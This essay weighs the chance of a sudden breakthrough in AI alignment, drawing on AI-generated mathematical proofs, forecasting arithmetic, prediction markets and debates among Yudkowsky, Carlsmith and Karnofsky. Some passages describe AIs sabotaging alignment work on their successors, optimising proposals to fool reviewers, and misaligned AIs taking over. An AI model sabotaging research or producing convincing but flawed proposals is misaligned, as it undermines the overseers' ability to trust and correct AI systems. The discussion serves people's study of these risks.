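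On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and means, roughly, that some expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, although Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by independent mathematicians. Several of the latest results seem to share a new mathematical framework, so the models may be producing general tools as well as answers.

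The new proof doesn't settle P versus NP, but Scott Aaronson, who helped discover one of the barriers to solving it, now feels for the first time that a proof may not be far off. "P versus NP" is also the last level before "impossible" on Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be. If AI systems solve problems of that kind within a few years, that level will sound much less discouraging.

These results are also relevant to whether a breakthrough could come suddenly. OpenAI says that in September its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the million-dollar questions, in about 88 hours. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. So it is disputed how much of the solution people had missed.

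### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean can verify that a proof is valid. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

This can go wrong even for expert teams. A group led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match OpenAI's written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless, but anyone who studies the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

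A valid proof may also repeat a known result. On Christmas morning in 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that an AI had been the first to solve Problem 333 on Bloom's list. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had solved it in 1977.

For their 68 conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat. It rejects a proof that establishes a theorem only resembling the conjecture, changes the meaning of a term, or assumes the conclusion. It can do this because people wrote down the exact statement of each conjecture beforehand and kept a copy that the AI couldn't alter.

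When nobody can write a problem in Lean, people have to read the proofs. In a project called First Proof, four AI systems attempted ten problems that their authors had solved but never published. Thirty referees graded the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. At least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. The organizers would have to repeat the grading for every new system. Some mathematicians complain that models bury crucial mistakes in tedious calculations, where readers can easily miss them.

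### Why alignment is harder to check

To use a proof checker on alignment, somebody would first have to state the claim in mathematics. Nobody knows how to do that for a claim like "this AI will go on doing what its developers intend once it is far more capable than they are". Even with a good formal statement, the proof would be about a mathematical description of an AI, and people would still have to show that the real system matches the description.

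Experiments can't settle whether an alignment method will work on far more capable models, because success on current models is weak evidence and researchers don't agree on any test that would be decisive. This is the main objection to expecting AI to do for alignment what it has done for mathematics. A model can try thousands of Erdős problems and be useful even if it is wrong about nearly all of them, because a computer can reject the bad proofs. If an AI produced a thousand alignment methods, people would have to assess the argument for each one.

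Adamczewski and Bloom also note that their 68 conjectures test how well an AI solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Alignment may still need a lot of work to find the right statements. For example, the shutdown problem only became a mathematical question after people had worked out what they wanted from an agent with an off switch.

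In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research includes experiments on existing models, such as tests on model organisms, and people can evaluate it much as they evaluate other experimental science. Conceptual research covers questions such as which dangers to expect from superintelligent AI and why a method should keep working on such AI. Researchers have neither quick experiments nor formal proofs to settle these questions, and experts have disagreed about them for years. Carlsmith therefore expects empirical work to be easier to automate safely, and hopes that progress on it will help people trust AI with conceptual work.

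Early evidence about AI systems as researchers is limited. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers. It didn't directly compare people with AI, so it can't show whether the AI would find ideas that people miss.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on two questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is a very small sample, and it doesn't show what a later model would do. Still, the result fits Carlsmith's worry, because the agents could do the work that a computer can check but failed when experts judged the research as a whole.

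Some parts of alignment look like mathematics, and for those parts the record of 2026 is directly encouraging. An AI might find a design that meets MIRI's shutdown requirements in the environments that matter, or prove that none exists. Either result would be useful and people could check it, but neither would be a breakthrough by itself.

### Solutions that only look right

A LessWrong contributor imagined an alignment proposal that the field's best-known critics study for a long time without finding a flaw. Developers try it on a weak AI, which stops deceiving people and starts behaving well. The writer would still be afraid to use it on a superintelligent AI, and guessed that for every true solution there are dozens of false ones with flaws too subtle for anyone to spot.

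How much this matters depends on how often reviewers pass a bad proposal. Suppose there are 24 flawed proposals for every sound one, and that reviewers always approve the sound one:

| Share of flawed proposals that reviewers approve | Chance that an approved proposal is sound |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.04% | 99% |

A reviewer who misses one flawed paper in a hundred would be excellent in ordinary research, but here would leave almost a one in five chance of relying on a method that doesn't work.

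Nobody knows the real ratio, and there may be no way to count flaws that nobody can notice. Mistakes are also harder to spot in a complicated proposal than in a simple one, and a good solution might be simple. One researcher who replied accepted that a superintelligent AI could design a plan to fool him. He was much less sure that such a plan would turn up early in a search that wasn't designed to fool anyone, and he expected the risk to fall as the theory improved.

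That reply is less comforting when an AI does the searching. If developers train it to produce proposals that reviewers approve, a convincing mistake earns as much reward as a real solution. The search would then, in effect, select for mistakes that fool people, even if the AI had no wish to deceive them.

The same researcher thought "can't see how it fails" was too low a bar. He wanted a positive argument that the proposal works, and another that people could recover if everybody has missed something. The second may be easier to make, since it doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake.

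### Would such an AI already be dangerous?

Yudkowsky thinks the plan to have AI solve alignment is circular. He argues that an AI able to do this would already be dangerous, because the work requires a deep understanding of minds and how to build them. Developers would therefore have to align the AI before they could trust its answer. In *AGI Ruin*, he also says that no AI could produce an output that is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check before using it.

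The mathematical results are some evidence against the idea that very hard intellectual work needs an AI nobody can contain. Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 inside a sealed environment with no network access, and the people who ran it could check the answer without trusting Astra. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that alignment research requires a lot of knowledge about human beings and AI systems, which number theory does not.

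Another reply is that developers could use AI systems about as good as the best human researchers, run many copies at high speed, and have them align a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, but that it could fail if people can't tell good research from bad, if the AIs sabotage the work, or if there is too little time.

Sabotage is a particular concern because the AI would be helping to decide how much people control its successors. Developers can reduce the risk by giving it narrow tasks with checkable results and by having other models look for flaws. These precautions work best on empirical research and offer less protection if the sabotage is a plausible argument about systems that don't exist yet.

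AI may also speed up capability research, which makes alignment more urgent. Developers can usually measure whether a change makes a model more capable, so capability research is easier to automate than much of alignment. In the earlier example, a single insight with an average wait of thirty years had a 15% chance of arriving before a deadline five years away. If AI halves the time until the deadline and makes the search for the insight three times faster, the chance rises to 22%. If AI halves the time but makes the search only one and a half times faster, the chance falls to 12%, even though researchers get more done each year.

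## How should a forecaster put a number on it?

To estimate a probability from this evidence, a forecaster can define the event and its deadline, choose a starting figure, group past attempts that share an idea, allow for known obstacles, adjust for help from AI systems, and multiply by the chance that people use the solution in time. Nearly every input is a guess, but two people who get different answers can go down the list to see which guesses they disagree about.

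### Defining the event and the deadline

"Alignment will be solved" is too vague to forecast. One commenter on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, part of a 2026 series on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* asked whether robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. Jasmine Brazilek, one of the organizers, explained that "disagree" covered both people who think later training is enough and people who think the field needs a new paradigm. Those are nearly opposite views about whether alignment needs a breakthrough. Michael Dickens, commenting on the same question, expects no current approach to work and thinks a working one would be "something completely different".

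A usable definition of a breakthrough might be that somebody has published a method for aligning AI far more capable than people, and most alignment researchers who have studied the method think it would probably work. Those researchers could be wrong, but nobody has a better test.

The deadline is the day somebody builds an AI that people can no longer correct. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, so it makes sense to use a range of dates. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, provides one such range. In late October 2026, its median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of arrival after October 2036. These dates are a reasonable stand-in for the deadline, although people might still be able to correct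 a general AI system.

### A starting figure

Different reference classes give very different chances of solving alignment in the next four years. If alignment is like a famous mathematical conjecture, Bergal's half-life of 117 years gives about 2%. The version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on how you divide up the time gives about 15%, if you count 23 years of searching since 2003.

Effort is probably a better measure than years because the field has grown so much. Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to count effort in doublings. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same benefit. This would apply to alignment even if the solution consists of many small results.

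Suppose researchers have done 10,000 person-years of work, a figure within the estimated range of 3,600 to 27,000, and that a solution needs at most 3.5 million, about as much as rocketry took up to Apollo. If the difficulty is log-uniform between those limits, the chance that one more doubling of effort succeeds is

ln 2 / ln(3,500,000 / 10,000) = 0.693 / 5.86 ≈ 12%

Using the lowest and highest estimates of past work changes this only to 10% and 14%.

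### Why more past work raises the figure

The model gives better odds after 27,000 person-years of failure than after 3,600 because it has an upper limit: it assumes that 3.5 million person-years would certainly be enough. Each failure rules out some of the easier possibilities, leaving the same total probability spread over a shorter range. Similarly, each time Holmes smashes a bust without finding the pearl, the next one is more likely to contain it.

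Doubling the total effort also takes much more work if people have already done more. The next 1,000 person-years have a 3.6% chance of success if people have already put in 3,600, but only a 0.7% chance if they have put in 27,000.

The effect disappears without an upper limit. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a forecaster who knows only how much work on a problem has failed and has no idea of the problem's scale. The result is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a solution needs more than *x* times the effort so far is 1/x^α. The chance of success before total effort doubles is 1 − 1/2^α, however much work has failed.

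The number α determines how likely extreme difficulty is, and a forecaster can't derive it from ignorance alone. The essay suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved. That estimate would probably be too high, because it leaves out problems nobody has solved. An α of about 0.18 would give the same 12% as before.

### Shared ideas and known obstacles

The effort figures count every person-year equally, although many people worked on the same few ideas. If only a third of the 10,000 person-years explored anything new, the estimate falls from 12% to 10%. Overlap therefore matters little in this model, as long as future work is about as repetitive as past work.

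Past failures matter more if you count attempts. The main programs fall into about five families: MIRI's mathematics, better human judges, eliciting latent knowledge, training on human text and ratings, and interpretability. In the earlier example, the failure of five ideas with a 10% chance each lowered the probability that a solution exists from 50% to 37%. Two new families would then have about a 7% chance together of finding one. This count is harsh because it treats all five families as failures, though people are still working on some of them.

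Known obstacles need a separate adjustment and are easy to count twice. MIRI's work on the shutdown problem failed, but it also produced an explanation of why. The failure is already included in the 10,000 person-years, so only the explanation is new evidence. The forecaster should ask how much more likely researchers would be to find such broad reasons for failure if no solution existed than if one did.

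It seems reasonable to start with some probability that alignment has no solution. According to *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’*, researchers tend to claim that it is solvable in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, and few have explained what they mean.

Suppose a forecaster began with a 10% probability that no solution exists within 3.5 million person-years, and thought that a solution might take as few as 10. After 10,000 person-years of failure, the probability that there is no solution in that range should be about 20%. If the explanations researchers have found are 1.8 times as likely when there is no solution, the probability rises to 30%. That leaves a 70% chance that a solution exists within the range, and 70% of 12% is about 8%.

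A forecaster should put more weight on "no solution" the more work researchers have done without success. This adjustment lowers the 10% to 14% range to about 7% to 9%.

The 8% is the chance of finding *any* solution in the next doubling, including one that people build up gradually. How much time that represents depends on how fast the field grows. If total effort doubles every four years, the Metaculus dates give these results:

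| Deadline | Doublings by then | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 0.35 | 3% |
| November 2030 | 1 | 8% |
| October 2036 | 2.5 | 21% |

If you treat the three dates as equally likely, the average is about 11%. A forecaster who uses only the median date misses the possibility that researchers will have much longer.

### Help from AI, and time to use it

AI systems could do some of the research, and a forecaster can count that as extra effort. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike suggests that if models turn out to be bad at choosing what to investigate, researchers could let them try many things, filter the results, and have them repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This should work better for empirical research than for conceptual research.

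A moderate guess is that AI adds half a doubling before the deadline, after allowing for the chance that it also brings the deadline closer. That is equivalent to about 8,000 more person-years and raises the estimate from 8% to 12%. Many copies of one model would add less if they all miss the same things.

Developers then have to recognize the solution, make it work on their own systems, and accept its drawbacks, all before a competitor builds something dangerous. If there is a 50% chance that they manage this, the 12% becomes 6%. A forecaster who has already set an earlier deadline to leave time for these steps should skip this factor.

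To get the chance of a sudden breakthrough, you multiply again by the share of solutions that would come from a single new idea. AI Impacts found that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of progress in the average technology trend it studied. A single idea doesn't have to produce such a large jump, so 30% might be a fair guess. That gives about a 2% chance of a sudden breakthrough that people use in time.

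### A pessimist's numbers and an optimist's

The pessimist here finds the obstacles in *AGI Ruin* convincing and expects little useful help from AI. The optimist thinks alignment needs at most a tenth as much work as Apollo and that AI will do a great deal of it. All of these inputs are invented except the 14%, which comes from AI Impacts:

| | Pessimist | Middle | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most person-years a solution could need | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | 350,000 |
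| Chance of success per doubling | 11.8% | 11.8% | 19.5% |
| Doublings before the deadline, including AI's work | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that a solution exists within the range | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that people use it in time | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| **Any solution, in time** | **0.6%** | **6%** | **42%** |
| Share of solutions that come suddenly | 80% | 30% | 14% |
| **Sudden breakthrough, in time** | **0.5%** | **2%** | **6%** |

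The optimist gives alignment being solved at all a probability about 70 times the pessimist's, but gives a sudden solution a probability only about 12 times as high. The gap is smaller for a sudden solution because the optimist mostly expects gradual success, while the pessimist thinks gradual work will fail and places nearly all hope in a new idea. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about alignment and still not expect a breakthrough.

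No single input explains the gap. If the pessimist accepted the middle figure of 70% for the chance that a solution exists, the chance of any solution in time would rise only from 0.6% to 2%.

The pessimist's chance of *finding* a solution in the next doubling is about 2.4%. One forum commenter's rule of thumb is that a forecaster who puts the chance of solving a problem in the next doubling below 3% needs strong signs that it is hard, such as a need for concepts the forecaster has tried and failed to understand. The pessimist would say that the obstacles are such signs, but if the obstacles have exceptions, 2.4% is too low.

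Multiplying single best guesses hides a lot of uncertainty, as it does with the Fermi paradox. Inputs that look just as reasonable could easily change the middle answer of 6% to 1% or 20%.

### Published forecasts

Other people's forecasts are a useful check, but most of them are about slightly different events:

| Question | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Will the control problem be solved before AGI? | April 2022 | 10% |
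| The same question, specifying "weak" AGI | November 2025 | 1% |
| Will OpenAI announce by June 30, 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence? | June 2026 | 1% |
| Will OpenAI say before 2030 that it knows how to align a superintelligence safely? | September 2025 | 21% |
| A year after AGI, will leading researchers and AIs agree on a clear plan for safe further development? | October 2025 | 35% |

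The 10% comes from Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from a contest on the site. In the essay, the *control problem* includes alignment and other ways of keeping AI safe, such as restricting what it can do. The question resolves as "no" if the solution comes after AGI, even if it comes before superintelligence.

By November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* had fallen to 1%, although the mean was 4.5% because some of the 212 forecasters were more hopeful. The deadline had also moved much closer. In October 2026, the site's median date for weak AGI was September 2027, with superintelligence expected 28 months later. A solution found during those 28 months might save everyone and still count as a "no", so the 1% is compatible with a higher chance of solving alignment in time.

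The two OpenAI questions are about announcements, and a company could announce a solution that doesn't work or find one and not announce it. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* has a deadline four years after OpenAI started its Superalignment project. *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* allows two and a half more years. The second forecast and the 35% in *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* both come from Manifold, where people bet play money. Very few people traded in either Manifold market, so both figures are weak evidence.

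Forecasters on Metaculus have also tried to predict what share of alignment experts will consider the techniques of the time sufficient in 2029 (*What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029*, 2025). The median forecast was about 30% in March 2025, 41% that September, and 20% by June 2026. These are forecasts of how many experts will be satisfied, so the latest figure should not be read as a 20% chance that alignment will be solved.

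In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), about 125 alignment researchers most often chose "somewhat disagree" in response to the statement that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the researchers also generally doubted that current agendas cover the range of plausible approaches well, which supports the optimists' claim that much of the search remains to be done.

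AE Studio, the company behind the survey, reports that under 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to be enough by the time AGI arrives. The company works on neglected approaches, so it stands to benefit somewhat from that conclusion. Someone who chose "somewhat disagree" could also have had a 40% chance in mind, or 5%, so that answer can't be read as a specific probability.

A forecaster can doubt that alignment will be solved and still think disaster is unlikely. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%. But nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction, which distorts the forecasters' incentives. The question also doesn't cover outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

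### Common errors

Roughly even odds don't follow from the fact that nobody has ruled out a breakthrough, though people sometimes settle on them for that reason. The pessimist who puts the chance at 0.5% hasn't ruled it out either. Even odds also can't be a neutral default, because the overall probability they imply depends on how the question is phrased. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 50% chance in each of the next four years has given it a 94% chance over the whole period.

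Repeated failures don't show that success is due, though some people feel they do. They would show this only if a solution were certain to turn up within some known amount of work, and nobody knows that it will.

Pessimists can easily count one failure several times. MIRI's unsuccessful work is part of the total effort, its explanations for the failure appear among the obstacles, and its leaders' gloom influences surveys and forecasts. Suppose the failure warrants a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a 50% probability that a solution exists to 44%. Counting it four times lowers the probability to 29%.

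Forecasters may also be tempted to change their definition of success. After a good year, an optimist may say that alignment is nearly solved because current models follow instructions, and a pessimist may answer that nobody can guarantee the safety of superintelligence forever. Both statements could be true, but the two people are defining success differently, so neither has given the other a reason to change their forecast.

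### Planning around a low probability

A 2% chance of a breakthrough can justify a lot of research when so much is at stake. Yudkowsky has long distrusted the argument that a long shot is worth pursuing because the chance of success is small if you continue but zero if you give up. He thinks people typically use it to avoid facing the flaws in a bad plan. Some of his readers replied that a long shot is fine as long as you weigh its benefits and drawbacks against those of the alternatives. That seems right, so the possibility that a research program will work isn't enough to justify it.

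Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" (2022) began by claiming that humanity would obviously not solve alignment. He suggested that people aim to improve the log odds of survival. On that scale, doubling the odds is equally valuable whether it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. Thinking this way may help people who would otherwise give up, but it is a bad way to compare the two improvements, because the second adds about 17 times as much to the chance of survival.

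Yudkowsky's more useful advice is about assumptions. A researcher may admit that a plan will probably fail, but reason that everyone will die if it fails, so they may as well assume it will work. When another unwelcome fact comes up, they assume that away too. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 0.2%. Yudkowsky says that even if this reasoning were ever sound, you could use it only once.

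He thinks the worlds that survive will mostly be ones where people planned for the situation they were really in, and had the resources and good sense to use unexpected good luck when it came. He also warns that surprises are more likely to hurt than help. If engineers misunderstand how a rocket works, it usually explodes rather than flying better than planned.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of improving the odds but calls Yudkowsky's slogan depressing. In card games, an *out* is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player who is behind should play so that they win if it comes. A critic noted that the outs people can think of may not be real, and may be only a few of those that exist. Someone who acts recklessly to pursue one out could ruin others without noticing.

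Akash and Thomas recommend writing your own list of possible miracles, then working back from each one to projects that would make it more likely or help people notice it in time. If the miracle is a gifted newcomer, you could look for people outside the US and Britain, where Akash and Thomas thought there had been little outreach. If it is a secure environment in which developers can watch an AI misbehave and try again, somebody has to build one. If it is cooperation between AI companies, better meetings between safety researchers and the people who make AI more capable might help.

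This doesn't require assuming that a particular miracle will happen. But a long list can make people too hopeful. Yudkowsky has warned that fifteen plausible stories about a good outcome give people fifteen chances to overestimate how plausible a story is.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagrees that success depends on a miracle. In 2023, he argued that people had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the alignment field stopped growing and produced no very surprising insights. He thought roughly human-level AI might be easy to align. Developers could train some AIs to find dangers in others, try to provoke bad behavior, and perhaps train models on their own internal states. Safe AIs might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help with research, security and enforcing safety standards.

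Karnofsky took three objections seriously. AI might leap past human level too quickly, even human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned AIs might be able to defeat many aligned ones. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right. If they are independent, there is at least a 12.5% chance that all three are wrong, which fits his estimate of "more than 10%". He admitted that his picture was vague and perhaps wishful. He also noted that models at the time had very little training by trial and error, and guessed that this would change for the worse, which it has, since developers now rely on such training much more.

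If Karnofsky is right, survival depends less on a breakthrough, though a breakthrough is no more likely. That changes which work is worth doing. The sensible plan if only a miracle can help is to buy time and support brilliant people with unusual ideas, but if luck and ordinary precautions might be enough, security, safety standards and good relations with regulators also matter. Karnofsky suspects that some researchers prefer to think only a miracle can help partly because they dislike that kind of work.

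Finding out how hard alignment is might be easier than solving it, and the answer would affect all of these plans. Good evidence that alignment will take fifty years would make a long halt to AI development much easier to justify. But researchers could succeed on the easy parts of the problem and still learn little about the hard ones, so they would have to test for the difficulties that pessimists predict.

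Giving extra weight to early deadlines also makes sense. The sooner dangerous AI arrives, the fewer people will have worked on alignment, so each additional person is more likely to make the difference. In the model above, an extra hundred person-years would be more than four times as likely to be decisive with a deadline in March 2028 as with one in October 2036.
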